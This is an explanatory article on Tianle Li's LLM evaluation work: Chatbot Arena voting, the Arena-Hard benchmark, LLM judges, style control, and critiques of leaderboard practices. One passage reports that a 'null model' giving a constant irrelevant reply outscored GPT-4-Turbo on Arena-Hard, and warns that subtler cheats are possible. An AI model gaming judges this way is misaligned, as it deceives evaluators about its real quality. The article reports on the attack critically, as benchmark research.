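# Tianle Li on Arena-Hard and benchmarking reward models for human preference

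## Who Tianle Li is and the human votes his work relies on

Tianle Li is a machine-learning researcher who, as an undergraduate at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on measuring how good large language models are. His best-known project is Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which one language model grades the answers of others. He also helped develop style control, a statistical correction for the effect of an answer's length and formatting on votes, and Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a test for the models that replace human judges during training. All three projects address the difficulty of measuring which answers people prefer. Asking people is the most direct method, but collecting votes takes time and money, and a cheaper automatic score may not agree with them.

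In *CS Ph.D. Statement of Purpose*, Li describes running into this problem on Chatbot Arena, the public site where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Human feedback was too slow and expensive to collect repeatedly during a training run, while the automatic benchmarks that developers could rerun at will often failed to match users' preferences. His broader view is that evaluation and training should inform each other, since better tests show developers what to fix in a model and experience of training shows them which tests are useful. The risk is that a test used to steer training stops being an independent check on it, a concern that critics of Chatbot Arena later emphasized.

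Li's CV, from early 2025, lists a Berkeley degree in electrical engineering and computer science from 2021 to May 2025. He joined Chatbot Arena in July 2023 through Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab. From May 2024 he also worked at Nexusflow, a start-up, on post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. By November 2025 his homepage listed him as a member of technical staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on a team called Science of RL (reinforcement learning), with work on Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1. That entry may be out of date, since SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026).

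Li describes his own share in each project fairly specifically, though he was writing to win a doctoral place. He says he led Arena-Hard, contributed methods for analysing and checking the votes on Chatbot Arena, and led work on the site's separate rankings, including style control and the category for hard prompts. For PPE, he worked on testing reward models against human preferences and on extending the tests to language models acting as judges. The author lists are consistent with his account. He and Wei-Lin Chiang share first place on Arena-Hard, and he, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Chiang have equal credit on style control. He is second, after Evan Frick, on PPE and fifth of eleven on the Chatbot Arena paper. His CV gives his title at the Berkeley lab as "Research Lead", but the project's old blog, run by LMArena, lists Chiang and Angelopoulos as leads and Li among fifteen contributors.

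Other researchers share his name, and author databases mix them up. The *Tianle Li* entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists the PPE paper alongside a method for locating faults in DC power lines and a study of language models' trouble with long prompts. Li's CV doesn't include the last two.

### From preferences to scores

Human preference enters a language model's training mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People first compare pairs of answers. Developers use those comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that people would like more. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads most of these answers, so if the reward model overrates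 long ones, training will tend to produce long answers whether or not people want them. Li and his colleagues therefore wanted to test a reward model before spending money on the training run.

An LLM judge does a similar job with less preparation. It is an ordinary large language model (LLM) that receives a question, two answers and an instruction to pick the better one. Developers mostly use judges to compare finished models and reward models to train new ones, but both can be used for either purpose.

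To turn a pile of such comparisons into a ranking, Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a logistic regression from 1952 that gives each competitor one strength score. If models A and B have scores ξ_A and ξ_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B)).

Suppose A's score is 1.2 and B's is 0.7. The difference is 0.5, e^−0.5 is about 0.61, and A should win with probability 1/1.61, or about 62%. Equal scores give 50%. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences. The public leaderboard converts these scores to the scale used for chess ratings, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a difference of 0.5 becomes roughly 87 points. A model's position on that scale is its Arena Score.

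The regression finds the scores that best fit all the recorded wins and losses. This is fairer than averaging wins, which would overrate a model that had faced weak opponents. It can also compare two models that never faced each other, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them. Developers usually train reward models with the same formula, applied to two answers instead of two models.

### Where the votes come from

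Chatbot Arena opened in April 2023, and its first large data release contained no votes. Lianmin Zheng, Chiang and colleagues including Li published one million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023). The conversations were collected between April and August 2023 from the Arena and from a demonstration page for Vicuna, an early open chatbot. Each record includes the model's name, the language and the output of OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful content. There are 777,453 conversations in English, with just under two user messages each on average. People wrote the questions, unlike those in datasets generated by language models.

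The dataset paper uses the conversations to train content-moderation models, build a safety benchmark, train models to follow instructions, and select difficult questions for a new benchmark. Li says he worked on the safety uses and analysed real jailbreak attempts, in which users use prompts to try to get around a model's restrictions. The selection of difficult questions was a direct precursor to Arena-Hard.

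These conversations may not represent ordinary use. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* describes them as "in the wild", but *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), which analyses the English part, treats them as evaluation sessions in which people came to probe and compare models and used adversarial and explicit prompts early in the conversation. The collection is therefore useful for studying jailbreaks but a less certain guide to what people want from an assistant at work.

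A second paper, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), reports about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on 50 models, gathered up to January 2024. In each comparison, which the site calls a battle, a user types any prompt and two anonymous models answer. The user then picks a winner, declares a tie, marks both as bad or keeps chatting until a winner is clear. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, and a keyword filter removes conversations that reveal a model's identity. About 77% of the conversations were in English, and the average one had 1.3 turns, so most votes were based on a single exchange.

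Chiang and colleagues pick each pair of models with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about that pair, because a vote between two evenly matched models is more informative than another win for a heavy favourite. In simulations built on past votes, this rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate pairwise win rates to a set precision, compared with 6,800 under random pairing. The difference was small for the Bradley-Terry scores shown on the leaderboard, which needed 16,400 votes instead of 17,200.

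The ranking also allows for uncertainty by setting a model's rank at one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. On 213,576 votes, GPT-4-Turbo came clearly first, while Claude 2.1 could have ranked anywhere from 6th to 18th. The intervals come from a method that remains valid in large samples even when people's preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. They account for noise in the votes but do not correct for unrepresentative voters or questions.

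The prompts were varied. An automatic grouping by topic found 600 clusters, the largest with only 1% of the total. Some topics separated models far better than others. Chiang and colleagues drew 30 prompts from each of several clusters and had GPT-4-Turbo judge GPT-4 against Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python but 53.3% on film recommendations, so a benchmark full of film questions would have shown the two models as nearly equal. The team then selected challenging prompts from across the clusters, using a procedure like the one in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. The resulting test showed a wider gap between commercial and open models than the established benchmark MT-Bench did.

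It is harder to establish whether ordinary users judge well. Chiang and colleagues asked experts to vote on battles that users had already judged, 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13b and others between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts, Berkeley graduate students, did not know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. GPT-4 also judged the answers.

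| Who agrees with whom | GPT-4-Turbo v. Llama-2-13b | GPT-4-Turbo v. GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| Crowd and GPT-4 judge | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| Expert 1 and GPT-4 judge | 81.0% | 76.3% |
| Expert 2 and GPT-4 judge | 78.5% | 79.3% |

Chiang and colleagues see these figures as validating the crowd's votes. They attribute most of the disagreement between experts to questions without a single right answer, and most of the crowd's shortfall to users who missed factual errors.

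The figures are weaker evidence than they look, because both pairings had a strong favourite. Against Llama-2-13b, GPT-4-Turbo won 81.2% of the crowd's votes and 89.4% of the first expert's. Two raters who voted for it at those rates without reading the answers would still agree in about 75% of battles, slightly more often than the crowd and that expert did. (Counting ties would lower the 75% somewhat.) The other crowd-expert pairs agree more often than this baseline, by about 5 to 12 percentage points. So the crowd and the experts clearly agree on which model is stronger, but there is less evidence that they agree on which answer is better in a given battle. Battles between closely matched models would have been a harder test.

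The rows about GPT-4 matter most for Li's later work. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with the crowd about as often as the experts did, and it cost far less than either group. This created an opportunity to build a benchmark without human voters.

Chiang and colleagues acknowledge further limits. They expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, and the prompts to come from a chat window instead of working products. The votes also measure helpfulness but not safety.

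### Private tests and unequal data

By 2025 developers were quoting Arena Scores in product launches and had reason to seek a high rank. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers and argued that the site's own practices had distorted its ranking. Many of the authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They say the study grew out of their experience of submitting models.

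Their first complaint is that some providers could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under code names and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of several scores will on average be too high, even if all the variants are equally good. The size of the effect is unclear from their simulation, because the paper's summary gives about 100 points from 10 variants, while its main text gives about 50 points from 20.

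They also tried it on the live site. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is small. It corresponds to a win probability of about 52%, and each score had a margin of error of around 20 points. Still, the result shows that neighbouring places on the leaderboard can mean very little, and that a provider who submitted two copies could have published only the higher score.

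The second complaint is that some providers get much more data from the Arena than others. A provider that serves its own model there sees every prompt users send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated from battle counts that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had received 29.7% combined. On their busiest days, single models from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company. The site had also almost stopped using 205 of the 243 models in battles, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

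To find out how much such data helps a model, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times with equal amounts of training. They changed only the share of examples that came from Arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They then tested each version on the 500 prompts of Li's benchmark, Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as judge and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the opponent. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then to 49.9% as the share of Arena data increased. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

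Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to the Arena and did not carry over to general ability. The first claim is well supported, since a developer with Arena data can more than double a model's Arena-Hard win rate without any improvement on MMLU. The second is less certain because a single multiple-choice exam is weak evidence about general ability. Practice on real users' questions could make a model better at answering them without adding to its factual knowledge. The experiment also had no human voters, so it cannot distinguish a model that learned to help Arena users from one that learned to write answers GPT-4o rates highly.

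LMArena (later renamed Arena) responded on 9 May 2025 with *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, in which it thanked the critics and promised changes. It said its rules for testing models before release had existed since March 2024. A future policy would state explicitly that every provider may test several variants, as far as capacity allows, and the site would mark retired models. On the inflated scores, LMArena argued that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly".

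That is a reasonable answer to part of the charge. Companies can properly use a benchmark to pick the variant that users prefer. The bias comes from picking a variant that scored well by luck, and it shrinks as new votes come in after release. But that takes time, and a company gets most of its publicity on the day its model enters the ranking. The site had been announcing models it had tested before release once they reached 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, so the votes that guided the choice also went into the first published score. The promise to spell out who may run private tests also suggests that the earlier rules were unclear to some providers.

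The two sides differ less about the facts of unequal data. In a later explanation of its methods, LMArena confirmed that it shows new and top-ranked models more often and returns a share of the data to providers. It presented both practices as benefits, the first because scores settle faster and users see the best systems, and the second because it helps providers improve their models. It also wrote that around 70% of each month's prompts are fresh, so models cannot prepare for them. Singh and colleagues had found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025, which is compatible with LMArena's figure. LMArena's inference that models cannot prepare is weak, however, because a model can gain from training on the kind of question Arena users ask without having seen the exact question.

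## Arena-Hard: hard prompts scored by a language model

Arena-Hard-Auto, or Arena-Hard, tests models on 500 difficult questions that people asked on Chatbot Arena, with a language model judging the answers instead of users. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the Arena, released the benchmark in April 2024. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang et al., 2024) puts the cost of testing one model at about $20, cheap enough for a developer to repeat the test throughout a training run.

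### Choosing the prompts

Li and colleagues wrote BenchBuilder, an automatic pipeline, to find prompts that distinguish good models from one another. It starts from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and drops duplicates, multi-turn conversations and anything not in English. An embedding model then turns each remaining prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together, and a clustering algorithm groups them into about 4,000 topics.

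Next, GPT-4-Turbo gives each prompt one point for each of seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. "Yo, what up my brother" scores 0 and belongs to a cluster of greetings with a mean score of 2.7. A request for a program that counts the faces in every frame of a video and displays the number in the edited version scores 7. The score is only a rough guide to difficulty, because it measures how many kinds of demand a prompt makes. A question about who was US president in 1975 is easy but scores 4, because it is specific, needs knowledge, has an exact answer and counts as a real-world question.

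BenchBuilder discards every prompt that scores below 6 and every cluster with a mean score below 5. LMSYS's original announcement, *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, gave the cluster cut-off as 6, which would have excluded the face-counting prompt because its cluster averages 5.5. More than 500 clusters pass the paper's cut-off of 5. The pipeline picks 250 of them at random and takes two prompts from each, which keeps a few popular topics from filling the benchmark. Scoring all 200,000 prompts cost roughly $500.

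To check the scores, Li and colleagues compared GPT-4-Turbo's labels on 200 prompts with the majority vote of three other language models and found 85.6% agreement. No person labelled the prompts, so this shows only that the models apply similar criteria for a demanding question. In a more informative check, the team sampled 50 prompts at each score and found that GPT-4's lead over Llama-2-70b-chat grew as the score rose, with a similar pattern for two other pairs of models. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the seven qualities may favour technical subjects.

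### Judging the answers

The model under test answers all 500 prompts, and its answers are compared with a fixed set from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (GPT-4-0314). The judge, GPT-4-Turbo by default, sees both answers to a prompt and is instructed to write its own answer first, then correct any mistakes in the other two and compare them. It must finish with one of five labels: A significantly better, A slightly better, a tie, B slightly better or B significantly better. Because LLM judges can favour whichever answer comes first, the judge sees every pair in both orders, which makes 1,000 judgments per model.

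A slight preference counts as one win, a significant preference as three and a tie as half a win. A Bradley-Terry model converts these results into strength scores and then into an expected win rate against the baseline, GPT-4-0314, which scores 50 by definition. Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4 and Llama-2-70b-chat 11.6. Because every model is compared only with the baseline, the regression has no indirect comparisons to reconcile, and a model's score is in effect its weighted win rate.

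The confidence intervals come from bootstrapping. The program draws a new sample of the same size from the existing judgments, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the scores. It does this 100 times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results. For Claude 3 Opus, this range was 57.9 to 62.9.

### Comparing the ranking with human votes

Li and colleagues tested the benchmark on 20 models and compared its ranking against the Arena's ranking from English-language votes in April 2024. They argued that a simple correlation between two rankings was too weak a test because it ignores how certain each ranking is, so they added three measures of their own.

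Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. Twenty models make 190 pairs. Arena-Hard separated 166 of them (87.4%), while MT-Bench, an older benchmark with an LLM judge, separated 43 (22.6%). The Arena's own votes separated 163.

Confidence agreement also takes the order into account. Under the paper's definition, a pair of models scores 1 if the benchmark and the Arena both separate them and rank them the same way, −1 if both separate them but disagree on the order, and 0 if either cannot separate them. The scores are then averaged over all pairs. The reported agreement of 90.9% is impossible under that definition. Arena-Hard separated only 87.4% of pairs and the Arena 85.8%, so even perfect agreement could not exceed 85.8%.

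The figure is possible under the definition in LMSYS's April 2024 post, which averages only over pairs that the human votes separate. If Arena-Hard matched the Arena on 148 of those 163 pairs and left the other 15 undecided, it would score 90.8%. The published number almost certainly follows this narrower definition, so it leaves out the pairs that voters could not tell apart and does not measure how often Arena-Hard reports a clear difference where voters found none.

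The third measure, the Brier score, evaluates the benchmark's predictions as probability forecasts. For each pair of models, the bootstrap gives a probability p that one is worse than the other. The outcome o is 1 if the Arena ranks that model lower and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)² over all pairs, so lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, a forecast of 60% scores 0.16 or 0.36, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

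| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Confidence agreement | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 93.2% | 91.9% | 89.9% |
| Brier score | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The three benchmarks have similar rank correlations. Arena-Hard is much better than MT-Bench at distinguishing models with confidence, but its lead over AlpacaEval 2.0, another automatic benchmark, is modest. MT-Bench has a better Brier score than AlpacaEval even though it separates far fewer pairs, because the Brier score penalizes vague forecasts less than confident mistakes. LMSYS also scored a random sample of 20,000 human votes and got a Brier score of 0.08, slightly worse than Arena-Hard's 0.07. A $20 automatic test was therefore about as informative as 20,000 votes for ranking these 20 models. However, many of the 190 pairs were easy to rank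 because the models' Arena-Hard scores ranged from 8.6 for Vicuna-33b to 82.6 for a version of GPT-4-Turbo.

### How much depends on the prompts and the judge

To test whether the selection of prompts mattered, Li and colleagues built two benchmarks from 500 random Arena prompts each, and showed the judge each pair of answers in one order only. The random sets still separated 74.7% and 76.3% of pairs of models, not far below Arena-Hard's 80.5%. Their rank correlations with the human ranking were much worse, at 64.7% and 72.5% compared with 94.7%, and one had a Brier score of 0.215, barely better than forecasting 50% for every pair. With random prompts, the judge still found clear differences between models, but voters often did not share them, so BenchBuilder's main contribution was to bring the ranking closer to the voters'.

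The result also held outside the Arena. The pipeline produced a 250-prompt benchmark from 150,000 prompts in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. This benchmark had 88.6% confidence agreement, compared with 36.4% for a random set of the same size.

The choice of judge mattered about as much as the choice of prompts:

| Judge | Separability | Confidence agreement | Rank correlation | Brier score |
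|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 87.4% | 90.9% | 93.2% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.1% | 84.8% | 95.2% | 0.064 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 83.7% | 66.7% | 77.0% | 0.170 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.6% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 0.196 |
| GPT-4-Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.5% | 91.5% | 96.5% | 0.065 |

When Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4-Turbo as judge, its own score rose by 11.4 points, Claude 3 Sonnet's by 16.8 and Claude 3 Haiku's by 14.6. LMSYS described this as potential self-bias, but two open models unrelated to Claude, Yi-34B-Chat and Starling-LM-7B-beta, gained more, at 23.5 and 22 points, and Claude still ranked a GPT-4-Turbo model above itself. Claude's leniency as a judge probably explains much of the change. LMSYS read the judgments and found that Claude rarely called an answer "significantly better" and often treated errors in code or mathematics as minor, which would raise the scores of most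 models that usually lose to the baseline.

Later work supports the idea that judges differ greatly in strictness. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark answers as right or wrong. Switching the judge changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, though design choices rarely affected accuracy.

GPT-4-Turbo showed slight favouritism too. Compared with the human ranking, it placed five OpenAI models 0.6 places too high on average and four Claude models 0.8 places too low. Li and colleagues proposed combining its judgments with Gemini 1.5 Pro's, which changed the averages to 0.4 places too low for OpenAI and 0.4 too high for Claude. The combination had the best rank correlation of any judge they tried. Adding Gemini risks favouring Google's own models, but they did not report whether it did.

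### Version 2.0

Scores on the first version soon began to approach the maximum, as newer models won almost every comparison with a baseline model from March 2023. In November 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 92.0, according to the leaderboard in Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a copy of the project's documentation.

A preview of version 2.0 followed in April 2025. LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, shows updates on 24 April and 1 May. The only contributor to LMArena's accompanying *arena-hard-viewer*, a tool for browsing the judgments, is a user called Timmli, who may be Li. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto*, an automatic summary of the code repository, lists 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. The baseline for the hard prompts is OpenAI's o3-mini. Of the hard prompts, 253 concern coding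 and 247 mathematics, so the main part of the new version is narrower than its name suggests.

LMArena does not appear to have published a comparison of version 2.0 with human votes. When Li, Chiang and colleagues (2025) presented the peer-reviewed paper at the machine-learning conference ICML that July, its abstract still gave the results for the original benchmark. Those results may not hold for version 2.0, because its prompts, judges and baseline are all different.

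There is also little sign of developers using version 2.0 in 2026. SourcePulse's snapshot from around January showed no code changes in the previous six months. The clearest use since then is a test of the benchmark itself. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 repeatedly judge the same GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini answers to the 500 hard prompts. An earlier run under Arena-Hard's own scoring rules had given GPT-4.1 mini 48.0%, close to the published 48.6%.

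Three runs with identical settings gave overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 on Yorke's simpler scale. Yet an average of 21.2% of prompts switched between win, loss and tie from one run to another. These changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. Most of the changed prompts were close calls. On a rerun, 43.4% of the prompts that the judge had scored as exact ties changed, compared with about 5% of those with a clear winner.

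Changing the judge made individual verdicts even less stable. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the overall score by only 0.18 points but changed the outcome on 38.3% of prompts. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by about 4 points. In one programming task, GPT-4.1 rated code that failed all three examples in the question as decisively better than code that passed them, then reversed its verdict on a rerun.

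Yorke chose two models with nearly equal scores, which makes changes more likely than for most pairs. The study also had no human votes, so it measures consistency and cannot show which judge was right. Even so, Arena-Hard's total score is steady enough to compare two models several points apart, but a single verdict is a poor label for training a reward model. Small differences in rank are also unreliable. The same answers from GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models in the three runs.

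Differences between leading models may now be too small for many automatic tests to detect. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined benchmarks in which LLM judges grade each answer separately. On three of four question sets, differences between ten frontier models accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores. The study attributes this to grading answers one at a time. Arena-Hard compares answers in pairs, so it may do better, though Yorke's results suggest that it also has trouble separating closely matched models.

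### Two criticisms of the judge

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, argue that Arena-Hard's orderly rankings hide incoherent judgments. They asked four LLM judges to compare answers to Arena-Hard's prompts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. If the judges had followed these criteria, a regression on the five scores should have predicted the verdict. The regression left 26.2% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 44.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 90.5% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The five criteria were also hard to tell apart, with correlations above 0.93 between most of them.

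This is weaker evidence against Arena-Hard than it first appears. Arena-Hard does not ask its judge for separate scores, and it has the judge write its own answer first, which Feuer and colleagues forbade. None of their four judges was GPT-4-Turbo, Arena-Hard's default. They also told the judges to weight the criteria differently for each task, so a regression with one set of weights for all tasks would leave some variation unexplained even if a judge followed the instructions perfectly. In the two groups of tests behind DeepSeek's highest figures, about 13% and 17% of its scores were unreadable, and the program recorded them as "no preference". The high correlations may partly reflect the choice of models, since one group ranged from OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and a much better model tends to win on every criterion.

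Feuer and colleagues also argue that the Bradley-Terry step erases real uncertainty by forcing the models into a consistent order, because the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation between models after it. But Arena-Hard compares every model with the same baseline, so its data contain no cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Averaging 1,000 judgments per model is a simpler explanation for the smooth result. Their claim that the published intervals omit important uncertainty is better supported. The intervals come from bootstrapping one judge's verdicts, so they don't include the variation between judges, and changing the judge moved some scores by more than 20 points in LMSYS's own test. These criticisms make it harder to say why a model won, but they don't contradict the agreement with human votes that Li and colleagues measured, because Feuer and colleagues did not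 compare any ranking with human votes.

The other criticism concerns deliberate cheating. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant response to every prompt, scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard, slightly above the 82.6 that a version of GPT-4-Turbo had on the official leaderboard. The null model also reached top-ranked scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench, so other benchmarks share the weakness. Anyone who read the responses would notice this cheat at once, but the paper warns that an adversary could use a language model to produce subtler ones. The finding does not show that the scores of honestly built models are wrong, but a high score from an unknown developer is weak evidence until someone has read the model's responses.

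Li and his co-authors do not appear to have replied publicly to either paper. The nearest thing to a reply came from Arena in the dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which had used Arena-Hard to measure the benefit of training on Arena data. Arena objected that Arena-Hard, which uses no human labels, was "not representative of Chatbot Arena". Yet the documentation that Ecosyste.ms preserves recommends Arena-Hard to developers who want to know how their model might perform there. Both positions can be defended, because a test may predict the human ranking of models that were not tuned to it and still mislead about one that was, but the documentation did not warn developers of this risk.

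## Separating writing style from substance in votes and judgments

An automatic benchmark can disagree with Chatbot Arena's voters because it uses different questions, or because its judge and the voters react differently to how an answer is written. In 2024, Li and his colleagues worked on both problems by making a separate ranking from votes on hard prompts and adding answer length and formatting to the regression behind the Arena Score.

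### Votes on hard prompts

Li, Chiang and Dunlap used Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, to check more than a million Arena prompts for the seven qualities that BenchBuilder uses (*Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, May 2024). The Hard Prompts category includes only votes on prompts with at least six of these qualities, about 20% of prompts at the time. Llama-3-70B only sorts the prompts, and users' votes still decide the ranking.

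Llama-3-8B, a small model, had been level with GPT-4-0314 on English prompts but dropped sharply on the hard ones. Claude 3 Opus overtook Llama-3-70B, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1 also improved. The Llama 3 models' popularity apparently came partly from easy questions.

Li, Chiang and colleagues found in *Chatbot Arena Categories* that the share of hard prompts had been rising since the site opened and went up during the school year, possibly because of homework. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), hard prompts made up about a third of all prompts by November 2025, and the site added a stricter "Expert" category containing only 5.5% of all prompts.

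The Hard Prompts category is a fairer comparison for Arena-Hard than the overall ranking because both use the same cut-off of six qualities. The match is imperfect because Arena-Hard takes two prompts from each topic, while Hard Prompts includes topics in proportion to their popularity. The correlations that Li and colleagues report for their 20 models imply that Arena-Hard orders 19 of the 190 model pairs differently from the overall English ranking, but only 12 differently from the Hard Prompts ranking.

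### Adding style to the regression

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, which Li wrote with Angelopoulos and Chiang in August 2024, began with the question of why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high on the Arena while Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. The three suspected that voters were rewarding long answers and Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text.

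Their solution adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature: length in tokens (the word fragments that models process), number of headers, number of bold elements or number of lists. Each γ is the effect of the corresponding feature on the vote. The regression estimates the γs and the models' strengths together, from the same battles. It can separate them because the difference in length between two models' answers varies from battle to battle. If models tend to do better when their answers are unusually long, the regression attributes that advantage to length. The scores ξ then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

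The length difference is proportional:

(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 20/60, or about 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. Both pairs differ by 20 tokens, but a reader would notice the difference only in the shorter pair.

With all four features in the regression, the coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Their meaning depends on a step that LMSYS calls only "normalize", which most likely means dividing each feature by its standard deviation, the typical size of its variation between battles. On that reading, when two models are equally strong, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation wins 1/(1 + e^−0.249), or about 56%, of the time. That advantage is worth about 43 points on the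 leaderboard. The same difference in lists gives a win rate below 51%. If the coefficient applied to the raw proportion instead, an answer twice as long as its rival would win only 52% of the time.

Formatting looks more important when length is left out. The coefficient for lists is then 0.111, more than three times as high, because long answers tend to contain more lists. The effect on the ranking was large for some models:

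| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The changes support the original suspicion about GPT-4o-mini and Claude. ChatGPT-4o stayed first, so style did not account for its lead. LMSYS also wrote that Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change and it moved only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

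Style control later became the Arena's default for ordinary chat. *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same method for its own ratings, dates the change to May 2025. In August 2025, however, Arena switched its ranking of web-search models back to the plain Bradley-Terry model, because style affected those votes differently. Arena has since used the style-control technique to correct for other distortions, adding terms in May 2026 for voters' preference for the answer on the left and for an advantage models had when a model from the same company had written an earlier part of the conversation.

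### Style in the judge's verdicts

LLM judges can also favour long answers, and may do so more strongly than people. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than humans did, and Llama-3.3-70B by 9.9 points more. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them by about 2 points less than humans did. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that four of five judges chose Markdown over plain prose 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for people, though the human figure comes from only two annotators and 30 pairs of answers.

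Arena-Hard therefore needs its own correction. Li and colleagues added similar style features to its regression and estimated their effects from the judge's verdicts instead of from votes. To see whether the correction worked, they told three models to change their style. One instruction asked for as much detail as possible, one for a chatty manner, one for as much Markdown as possible and one for none. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B:

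| Instruction | Average tokens | Score | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| More detail | 834 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| More Markdown | 601 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Chatty | 623 | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| No Markdown | 522 | 37.5 | 39.9 |

One sentence asking for detail raised the score by 9 points, and style control removed the whole gain. Without style control, the detailed versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5-Turbo also scored higher than the ordinary versions, but with it they scored lower. Style control reduced the correlation between score and average response length across the benchmark's models from 0.364 to 0.193.

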